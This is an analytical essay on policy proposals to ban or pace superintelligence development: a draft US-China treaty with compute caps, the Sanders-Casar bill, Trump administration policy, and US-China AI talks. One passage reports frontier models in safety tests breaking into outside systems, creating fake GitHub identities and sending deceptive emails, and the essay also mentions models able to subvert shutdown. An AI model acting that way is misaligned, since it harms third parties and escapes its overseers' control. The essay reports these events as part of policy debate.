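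The last premise is that one country's restraint does not protect it from another country's failure. The draft estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next developer would probably arrive in a couple of years. Leading executives accept the premise in principle. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other countries and companies also paused, and Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Amodei still wants to begin at home and use the American lead to allow for the delay. Supporters of a ban think the lead is too short for that,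 because alignment may take decades.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and until the public strongly supports building it. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of an earlier bill from Senator Sanders, names Bengio and another AI pioneer, Geoffrey Hinton, among the statement's supporters.

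The signatories span an unusual political range, from Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Bannon and Sanders also share an opposition to AI data centres, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Opposition to superintelligence therefore crosses party lines, but the signatories might not accept the same treaty, because the statement leaves open who would enforce the prohibition and what else governments would have to restrict to make it work.

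### Who would run the agreement

A draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would prohibit every member state from developing superintelligence or allowing activities that bring it materially closer. The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first members of an Executive Council, which could admit others. The council would act by consensus, so either country could block a decision. A technical body under a director-general would manage the details. In an emergency, it could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

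Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and its disputed status would complicate any treaty that China joined. To address this, the draft follows the precedent of nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities.

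### Thresholds for training and chips

The main limits apply to compute. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training, above 10²³ FLOP, of a model that predates the agreement | Ban |
| Other training above 10²² FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
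| Training below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

The ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be severe. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times that much to train its V3 model, which was near the frontier in 2025. OhmyNews puts current frontier models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the cap. The lower limit of 10²³ exists because developers have already released the weights of many large models. Governments cannot recall those weights, but they can try to stop people from using large amounts of compute to improve the models.

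Before a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also make exceptions to the thresholds, such as those for medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

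The limit on chips makes the limits on training harder to evade. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Somebody could do a small training run on undeclared chips, but a run above the cap would be impractically slow. Governments would have 120 days to find and register larger clusters and bring them into declared facilities. Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory onwards, and could limit annual production to keep any country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the treaty.

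The draft sets relatively light rules for running existing models because Scher and colleagues judged that, as of August 2025, those models could not contribute much to creating superintelligence. That judgement is out of date, since companies now use their models extensively to develop new ones. A ban that started today would also have to stop people from using existing models for forbidden research, which Scher and colleagues say would require more intrusive controls.

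### Why the draft restricts research

A fixed compute cap becomes weaker as researchers find ways to reach the same ability with less compute. The draft cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, in a little over six years a model trained at the 10²⁴ cap would match one that takes 10²⁷ today, since 3⁶ is 729 and the gap is a factor of 1,000. Progress could also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

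The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered computers, and better AI chips or ways of making them. Work on specific applications such as drug discovery or climate modelling could continue if it did not advance general abilities. A division of the technical body would decide which restricted research to forbid and which to permit under monitoring. Members could not fund, teach or publish forbidden research. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" and compare them with American law on nuclear secrets, which makes some information secret from the moment somebody produces it. Monitoring would rely on interviews, embedded auditors, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

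### Pressure on other countries, and a staged start

Members would by default refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to states outside the agreement. Joining would give a country access to both. If a state inside or outside the coalition tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, the draft would authorise cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI facilities. A state that used force would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. It could not use the threat of superintelligence as a pretext to annex territory or change another country's government.

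Scher and colleagues sketch one possible path in six stages, since they do not expect governments to accept all this at once. It begins with a joint declaration in which the American and Chinese leaders would renounce certain uses of AI, including first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two governments would then open secure channels between officials and warn each other before large training runs. Next, they would negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them. The full agreement would take effect only in the fourth stage. The last two stages cover the research needed to make superintelligence safe and, if that research succeeds, building it.

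The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 resembles the secure channels of the second stage. But Trump's speech in Shenzhen suggests that his government wants warnings about accidents without limits on development.

### How a ban would end

A state asked to stop developing a valuable technology will want to know when it may start again. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a July workshop paper (Finke 2026), examines that question for a compute cap signed by China and the members of NATO. The parties could raise the cap in steps, so the treaty needs conditions for relaxing the limits as well as for ending them. Finke argues that a good condition would, in order of priority, track whether the danger has passed, leave states enough freedom that they are willing to join, be easy to verify, and have worked in earlier treaties.

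None of the obvious conditions for lifting the cap has all four properties. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it has no connection to the danger, and companies could spend the final years preparing to race. A period without AI accidents would be weak evidence that more powerful systems were safe, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident on purpose. Progress in safety research tracks the danger best. The parties could require a capable model whose outputs researchers can fully explain, or appoint a council of experts to judge whether researchers had solved a list of problems. But experts do not yet agree on how much progress would be enough.

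Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. A state could also leave after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice, which is roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. That would let members respond if a country outside the treaty began to catch up.

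| Agreement | Duration | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Unlimited | 12 months' notice; the state must give up or disable its large AI chip clusters and chipmaking equipment |
| Finke's recommendation | 5 years, with a possible 2-year extension | 4 months' notice, after extraordinary events |
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), 1991 | 15 years, with 5-year extensions | 6 months' notice, after extraordinary events |
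| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Permitted after extraordinary events |

The two proposals differ most in what happens when the parties disagree. Under Finke's plan, a government that wanted to resume development could refuse every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the cap to expire. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the cap stays until the whole Executive Council agrees to change it, so one member could keep it in place long after the others thought superintelligence safe. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the cap, such as several years of success in alignment research and expert consensus that the methods work, but leave the details open. Governments would probably be more willing to sign Finke's version, though its cap would also be more likely to lapse.

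START limited nuclear launchers, and the ABM Treaty limited missile defences. Neither set a goal that would end the treaty once achieved. Both allowed a party to leave when events threatened its supreme interests, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, saying that it hindered defence against terrorists and rogue states. A ban on superintelligence would be less likely to survive such a departure, because one successful developer would be enough to defeat it. Scher and colleagues would therefore make departing states surrender their hardware, a condition they could not find in earlier treaties. This might work against a small state, but if the United States or China left, it would require that country's cooperation or the use of force.

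### The Sanders-Casar bill

The ban proposed in Congress is more permanent than the one in the draft treaty. Sanders and Representative Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, and no date or scientific finding would lift the prohibition. Development of other advanced AI would pause until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had safety rules and a review process in place. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

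The department would monitor frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command, and supervise the removal of those capabilities. It would also oversee the destruction of any superintelligence that was built. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as forced, permanent dissolution.

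To reach laboratories abroad, the bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls for the same purpose, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Diplomats would still have to negotiate most of what the draft treaty covers. The American ban would take effect whether or not other countries adopted one, so the bill would face the problem that Scher and colleagues identify in a unilateral pause.

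Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The bill has little chance of passing in the current Congress, and Sanders plans to reintroduce it in the session that begins in January.

On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency", Common Dreams (2026) reported. He pointed out that health departments close restaurants that make people sick, while Congress lets companies release a technology that experts say might kill everyone "without even the most basic safeguards". This is a good argument for testing and licensing but a weaker one for a permanent ban, since a restaurant can reopen once its kitchen is clean. Sanders's other argument supports a ban better. He conceded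 that his critics might be right and AI might turn out well, but said he "would rather be safe than sorry". This resembles the reasoning of Scher and colleagues about a 10 percent risk, and it convinces only people who think the harm done by caution is smaller than the danger it removes.

### Defining superintelligence in law

Critics object that a legislature cannot ban something it cannot define. In early September, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defined superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Some lawyers might have applied that definition to models already on sale. By the time the sponsors introduced the bill, the system had to exceed people "across most domains", as quoted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce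 Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover AI able to disempower humanity. The later wording is narrower, but it still doesn't specify how to count domains or which humans to use for comparison.

The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a system meets that definition, but inspectors would seldom need to apply it, because the coalition would presume that any unauthorised training above the compute limits was an attempt to build superintelligence. A developer can estimate the compute in advance, and an inspector can check the estimate.

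This reply largely answers the objection, but it would mean banning many harmless models along with dangerous ones. A statute would also need a measurable rule, which the new department could write, because researchers would risk 20 years in prison and American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what they forbid.

### The risk of war

A ban that permits military strikes could cause the kind of catastrophe it is supposed to prevent. A government might act on mistaken intelligence, or attack a data centre that also served hospitals or the armed forces. If the target belonged to a nuclear power, that country might retaliate.

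Scher and colleagues reply that states already claim the right to use force against weapons programmes they fear, and that clear rules would deter violations and make the use of force less arbitrary. Their precedents include the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 and the American-led bombing of Iraq in 1998. They also argue that unrestricted competition risks war too, because a country might attack first if a rival's AI was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

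The argument about competition is stronger than the precedents. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, so those cases are weak evidence of what would follow a strike on China or the United States. North Korea did build a bomb after leaving the NPT, and sanctions failed to stop it. The draft's members would promise not to retaliate against a justified strike, but a state that never joined would not be bound by that promise. Whether the clause is worth having depends on the premise about control. Someone who thinks an uncontrolled superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone can accept a considerable risk of war to prevent one, but someone who puts the danger at one in a hundred may reasonably refuse.

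### Power for the coalition

The draft would give the United States and China power over a technology that every country uses. American and Chinese inspectors could each refuse permission for a medium-sized training run anywhere in the coalition. Because the council decides by consensus, each of the two countries could block a finding against itself, a protection other members would lack. A government could also turn its power to monitor researchers and data centres against its own citizens.

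Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger but consider the present course worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. Their draft would prevent that and give governments time to design better institutions. They suggest limiting the new powers through narrow legal mandates, transparency and multilateral control. The council could also admit more countries.

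This is a good reply to someone who would leave the companies alone. It is less effective against Amodei, who would also put the companies under public oversight, but through American law and without giving China a veto over anyone's research. Smaller countries have another reason to hesitate, because the draft guarantees none of them a seat on the council. Nearly every country has joined the NPT, which also gives a few powers a privileged position, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and all three are believed to have nuclear weapons.

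## The case against slowing down and against global rules

Opponents of a slowdown believe that falling behind in AI is riskier for the United States than pressing ahead. The Trump administration holds this view and also rejects global rules on AI, though neither position requires the other. A government could regulate its own companies strictly without signing any international agreement, or exchange warnings with every other country while letting its companies develop AI as fast as they liked.

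### Leadership and national power

"Whoever wins SI wins," Trump told reporters at the White House on 20 November, according to Frudd (2026). The reasoning is that AI will improve weapons, intelligence work, industry and science, so the country that leads in AI will lead in most of what makes a state powerful. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, an essay for the legal site Lawfare, McBride and Thierer (2025) expect countries that control AI and its supply chains to gain strategic advantages, and compare today's competition to the pursuit of technological superiority in the Cold War. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, also says that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and reap the economic and military benefits.

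If that is right, an American slowdown would help China, which would keep going. In a 60 Minutes interview reported on 9 November, Trump said that if America did not have the technology, China would, putting the United States at "an unbelievable disadvantage" (Freedom Bunker, *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes*, 2026). In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of AI policy. Clayton says that "the risk of not being first is high" because a country in the lead can deal better with the dangers of AI, particularly those from its adversaries (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task*, 2026). Trump also makes an economic argument. On 14 September he posted that people worry about AI only because America is so far ahead, and told them "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" (Hindustan Times, *‘Only control AI needs is high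 IQ President’*).

The argument shows that a lead is worth having, but a delay loses the lead only if it is longer than the lead. Trump himself says China is a year behind. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day waiting period would use up only about four months of that lead, even if China did not slow down. The argument is much stronger against one country pausing for several years, and supporters of a ban accept this when they insist on a treaty that includes China.

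The belief that AI decides national power also makes its dangers harder to dismiss, because a system powerful enough to settle a contest between the United States and China could do enormous harm if its developers lost control of it. Being first would then be no advantage. Trump, however, told his interviewer, Ross Douthat, that the risk was "not nearly as real" as people say and that "very brilliant people" were watching every company. Someone who shares his estimate can reasonably want to race. Amodei thinks the danger is far greater. He also wants America to stay ahead, but would use some of the lead to reduce the danger.

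### American models as a defence

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the best defence against dangerous foreign models is for American laboratories "to continue at the frontier", as Frudd reports. A hospital can find and repair flaws in its software using the same model that an attacker would use to find them. Defenders need early access to models at least as good as the attackers'. If American companies slow down while Chinese ones continue, the attackers may get the better tools.

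Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), applies part of this argument. It directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI tools for defence. It also creates a clearinghouse in which government and industry look for software flaws, confirm them and distribute fixes.

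Bessent went further and wrongly said that any AI-based attack comes from the foreign models, which he called predominantly Chinese. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by early August, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its own tests in July, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safeguards, so the count is weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use. Bessent may have meant only deliberate attacks by foreign adversaries, but an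 American model that escapes its developer's control is also a threat to a hospital.

The argument for defence still holds despite this mistake, but it is stronger against some kinds of slowdown than others. During Amodei's waiting period, a company could still use its new model to look for software flaws. A cap on the pace of AI development would hurt defenders more, because it would delay the next defensive model. A ban on further progress would leave defenders with today's models for as long as it lasted, which would be safe only if the ban also stopped the attackers.

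### Global rules and authoritarian rivals

McBride and Thierer's main objection to treaties is that democracies would keep them and authoritarian governments would not. They argue that states cheat when a commitment threatens their security or prosperity, and that AI safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations". As a small example, they cite China's refusal to sign a non-binding blueprint on the military use of AI. In their view, rivals would use American restraint to catch up or move ahead.

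Inspections might solve this problem, but McBride and Thierer do not expect governments to allow them. Nuclear inspectors could look for parts that were scarce, expensive or difficult to move, but AI inspectors might need access to models, data and private code, which companies and governments guard for commercial and military reasons. Training an advanced model still takes a lot of money and computing power, but McBride and Thierer say this is changing rapidly, so there may soon be many more developers to watch.

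Opponents of global rules also doubt that governments could agree on what the rules should protect. People within a single country disagree about what makes a model "safe" or "fair", and a global limit on what models can do might restrict speech that the American constitution protects. Authoritarian governments could influence the definitions, just as Russia and China have promoted their own norms for the internet. The AI Action Plan similarly accuses several international bodies, including the United Nations, of proposing burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and says Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

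"Never" is too strong, because Iran, an authoritarian state, accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in a deal that China and Russia joined. Leicht's essay *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, which is sceptical of AI treaties, says that Iran mostly complied and credits the deal's narrow aim of controlling one danger from one country. The deal did not last, but the United States, not Iran, withdrew from it in 2018. The deal is good evidence that an authoritarian state can accept binding limits, but weaker evidence that China would, because China was helping to restrain another country and did not have to open its own facilities.

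The fear of one-sided restraint applies most strongly to limits that nobody can check. It applies much less to shared science or incident warnings, which would not slow American companies. McBride and Thierer call dialogue on AI safety wise but object to formally binding constraints. Their worry about free speech also matters less for a limit on computing power or a test of hacking ability, since neither requires governments to agree on which opinions a model may express.

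### Rules written too early

Vice President Vance warned in his Paris speech of February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. A law has to specify what it controls, and lawmakers who do not yet understand a technology may pick the wrong things. Companies then organise their work around the rule, and legislators or diplomats may need years to correct it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is an unintended example, since its light rules for running existing models were out of date within about a year.

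David Sacks, the investor who was Trump's first AI adviser, appears to object mainly to compulsion. Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the June order on 21 May, but put it off because he disliked "certain aspects" of it. The delay reportedly followed calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). When Altman and Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Sacks told AI leaders to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" (KUNR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). He has a point, since a company can slow down whenever it likes, and Anthropic later delayed training its next model. But under antitrust law, companies that want to slow down together may need the government's permission.

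Leicht thinks governments need a reason to want an international agreement before good design can help. Many researchers instead assume that a clever enough design would satisfy every government. After the First World War, the victorious powers kept competing to build warships despite the expense and the sensible arguments for stopping. A better draft treaty in 1919 would not have stopped them. They signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922, when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more naval power.

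He sees no comparable incentive for AI. Like Chatham House, he thinks the United States has little to gain from a treaty, and he adds that most other governments lack both the leverage and the expertise to press it. Even a well-designed agreement might not survive the negotiations, because governments will change their minds about AI several times during the talks. The European Union's AI Act, for example, began as a technical law on a marginal subject. When AI became politically important, national leaders took over from the specialists, reopened earlier compromises and almost let the law fail.

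Leicht therefore expects governments to reach narrow agreements in response to particular events, such as a serious cyberattack or an arms race that has become too expensive. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing fits both this prediction and Chatham House's. He warns that leaders in a crisis can make terrible agreements, as they did at Versailles in 1919, so he wants researchers to have short, practical proposals ready beforehand.

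Waiting for a crisis is risky because the first one may be too severe. The naval powers could wait because their race mostly cost them money, but supporters of a ban fear an accident that would leave nobody in a position to negotiate. Governments can also write early rules that are easier to correct. An agency could adjust Amodei's thresholds, and Finke's proposed cap would expire unless the parties extended it. Both designs reduce the danger of locking in a mistake, though an agency can also choose badly.

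### Trump's statements from September to November

Trump's public position softened over about two months. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He called the opposition to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China (The Korea Times, *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI*, 2026). Later that month he still called for the country to leave AI "exactly where it is". In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, published on 25 September, Gold (2026) described the White House and its allies as "lonely" in wanting faster development without government ground rules.

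In the interview reported on 9 November, Trump said he did not mind guardrails on AI safety, provided they did not put America in "a deep second position". On 19 November, in the Shenzhen speech that rejected "globalist regulation", he said AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. After the summit he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and that he was open to "reasonable" rules unless they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". On 20 November he told reporters that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but he gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

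These statements conflict less than they seem to. Trump has consistently refused rules that might make America lose its lead, and in November he still opposed global regulation. But he now accepts the need for some safety rules and is willing to work them out directly with Xi. According to CBS News' *10 takeaways from Trump's 60 Minutes interview*, the interview took place days after Republicans lost more than 40 House seats, which Trump attributed mostly to his own absence from the ballot and to the war with Iran. The timing suggests that domestic politics may have contributed to the change, but the meetings with Xi may have too.

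### The June executive order

The administration offers voluntary reviews and audits in place of binding rules, and the June order is the most detailed example. It directs officials to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners, who receive the model early so that they can strengthen their own defences.

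The 30 days are a compromise. The draft that Trump declined to sign in May allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. The final order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licences or approval before release. A company can therefore decline the review, and the order gives officials no power to block a model that performs badly.

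On 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House and agreed to a framework for these reviews. The administration does not plan to publish it. According to Nolan, the framework reportedly covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either condition. It appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. These include the Chinese models that most worry US officials.

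One reported provision, which goes further than the order's critics might expect, would have companies hold the model in a secure environment during the review and limit their own employees' access to it. A company that followed this strictly would have trouble using the model to develop a successor for up to 30 days, more than twice as long as Anthropic's own 14-day wait. But the provision's purpose is security, and a company could avoid the restriction by not submitting the model.

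People who otherwise disagree have criticized the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable rules, says that a rulebook cannot protect the public if only the companies have read it. Thierer, who supports light regulation and co-wrote the essay against treaties, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expects it to be more arbitrary than anything under President Biden. His objection is serious because a company that depends on the government's goodwill may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review, and without published criteria it cannot easily show that officials treated it unfairly.

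### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, calls for companies to supervise themselves. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the one-page document's four layers of oversight.

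| Layer | Who is responsible | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The company | Monitor models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from hacking other systems |
| Internal oversight | A team within the company | Make sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems |
| External assessment | An independent auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
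| Board oversight | An independent committee of directors | Receive reports from the other layers and see that the company fixes problems |

The third layer is the most valuable because it brings in someone from outside the company. But the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify how auditors should test, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. One company could hire a much stricter auditor than another, and both could say that they had complied. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could eventually reduce this problem.

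Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a company can ignore it without breaking the law. IANS, summarising a report by India Narrative, says the government will depend on companies' own assurances until it can assess advanced systems independently. The accord may still be useful as a first step. It says that turning its commitments into law may make sense as the technology develops, and its external assessments resemble the embedded evaluators that Amodei wants Congress to require. Anthropic has since let such evaluators in, but it had promised to do so before it signed the accord.

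### Jay Clayton's task force and the criminal law

On 4 October Trump put Clayton in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer and financial regulator with no background in the technology industry. The other members include Vance, Bessent, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

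The force has 120 days, until around 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the government should do about them. It will also examine how companies report hacks and other AI incidents, and how agencies could use their existing powers to respond better, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Its tasks are coordination and advice, so it will not check whether companies keep the accord. The force was to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, but in November Trump announced that Stephen Miller would replace her.

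The administration relies on criminal law for enforcement. Under the June order, the attorney general must prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Trump told 60 Minutes that the Justice Department had warned the leader of a major AI company to "get ready to go to jail", and that the person then changed course completely. He would not name the person. He also says his administration has stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

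Prosecution punishes specific misconduct and leaves careful companies free to move quickly. But it usually comes after the harm, and the main federal law against hacking targets people who knowingly or intentionally break into computers. Several of this summer's attacks by AI agents happened without anyone ordering them, so a prosecutor might struggle to prove that anyone at the company had committed that crime. A safety standard, by contrast, could require the company to secure its test environment before the agents started work.

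## The case for limited agreements with China, and what the talks have produced

Trump rejects global rules on AI, but since May 2026 his government has agreed with China to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Supporters of such limited agreements think rivals can work together against a few shared dangers while competing over everything else. They do not expect the two governments to trust each other. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) quotes a participant in long-running unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, who says the talks rest on "mutual interest".

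### The shared dangers

Biological weapons are the clearest case, because a pathogen that terrorists designed with an AI model could spread in both countries, whichever country the model came from. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing warns that small groups or even individuals could gain abilities that only advanced state laboratories once had. Some of the technical work already overlaps. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's.

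The two governments have less in common on cyberattacks, because each has its own hackers. They share an interest in stopping criminals and stray AI agents from damaging power grids or banks, but neither has offered to give up its own hacking operations.

Losing control of AI could threaten the Chinese Communist Party's hold on power. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a liberal policy institute in Washington, suggests that Beijing probably worries most about an American company rushing out a model it cannot control. That is a guess about Chinese motives, though Xi has said publicly that AI must always stay under human control. The report also acknowledges that Chinese experts use "loss of control" in many senses.

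The last shared danger is a war that neither side wants. If AI agents from one country broke into the other's infrastructure by accident, the victim might mistake it for a deliberate attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it had not ordered the intrusion.

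### Why warnings and tests are easier than limits

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action, in which each government adopts a safety practice because it helps at home, whatever the other does. If China ignored American advice on testing models for biological risks, the United States would be no worse off. Unlike a limit, such advice does not reduce the lead of a country that follows it, so neither side needs proof that the other is complying, and the two could begin without inspections.

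Governments can also share some tests while revealing very little. Officials can explain how they check whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen without handing over the model's weights or training code. Tests of hacking ability are more sensitive because they may show what a country's own hackers can do. The American government keeps its new cyber benchmark secret partly for that reason. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* therefore suggests that biological, chemical and nuclear risks may be the easiest place to start. The US Energy Department has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret environment since April 2024, and China's official AI safety framework lists the same kinds of misuse.

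The governments may not be far apart on which models to test, either. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, says that South Korean rules use about 10²⁶ FLOP as a reference point and that a Chinese framework has a special tier near the same level. The commentary goes too far in saying that "nobody disputes" its four main risks, which include mass manipulation, because Washington and Beijing would probably disagree about which political messages count as manipulation.

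### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The American and Chinese governments recognised the need for official talks on AI in November 2023 and held the first round in Geneva six months later, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), which describes the results as modest. The White House and the State Department led the American team. China's foreign ministry led the Chinese team, with support from several ministries concerned with technology and industry. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that the Americans came for specialised talks on AI risk, while China also wanted to steady the wider relationship.

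MacCarthy and Schonander say the discussion drifted into politics and trade because the United States had sent technical experts and China had sent diplomats. The Asia Society thinks the American team was also too general, with nobody from an institution that could test frontier models and had authority over them.

In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House account of the meeting. This was not a formal agreement, and MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither side's restraint depended on the other's. The leaders did not explain how much an AI system may do before a person decides, such as judging whether a radar signal is a missile.

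The talks stopped when Trump returned to office. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes someone who had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the talks but found the team uninterested.

### Beijing, May 2026

Official interest revived after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model publicly. Alarm in both capitals led officials to explore an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Trump and Xi then agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed the agreement at a briefing on 19 May (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*).

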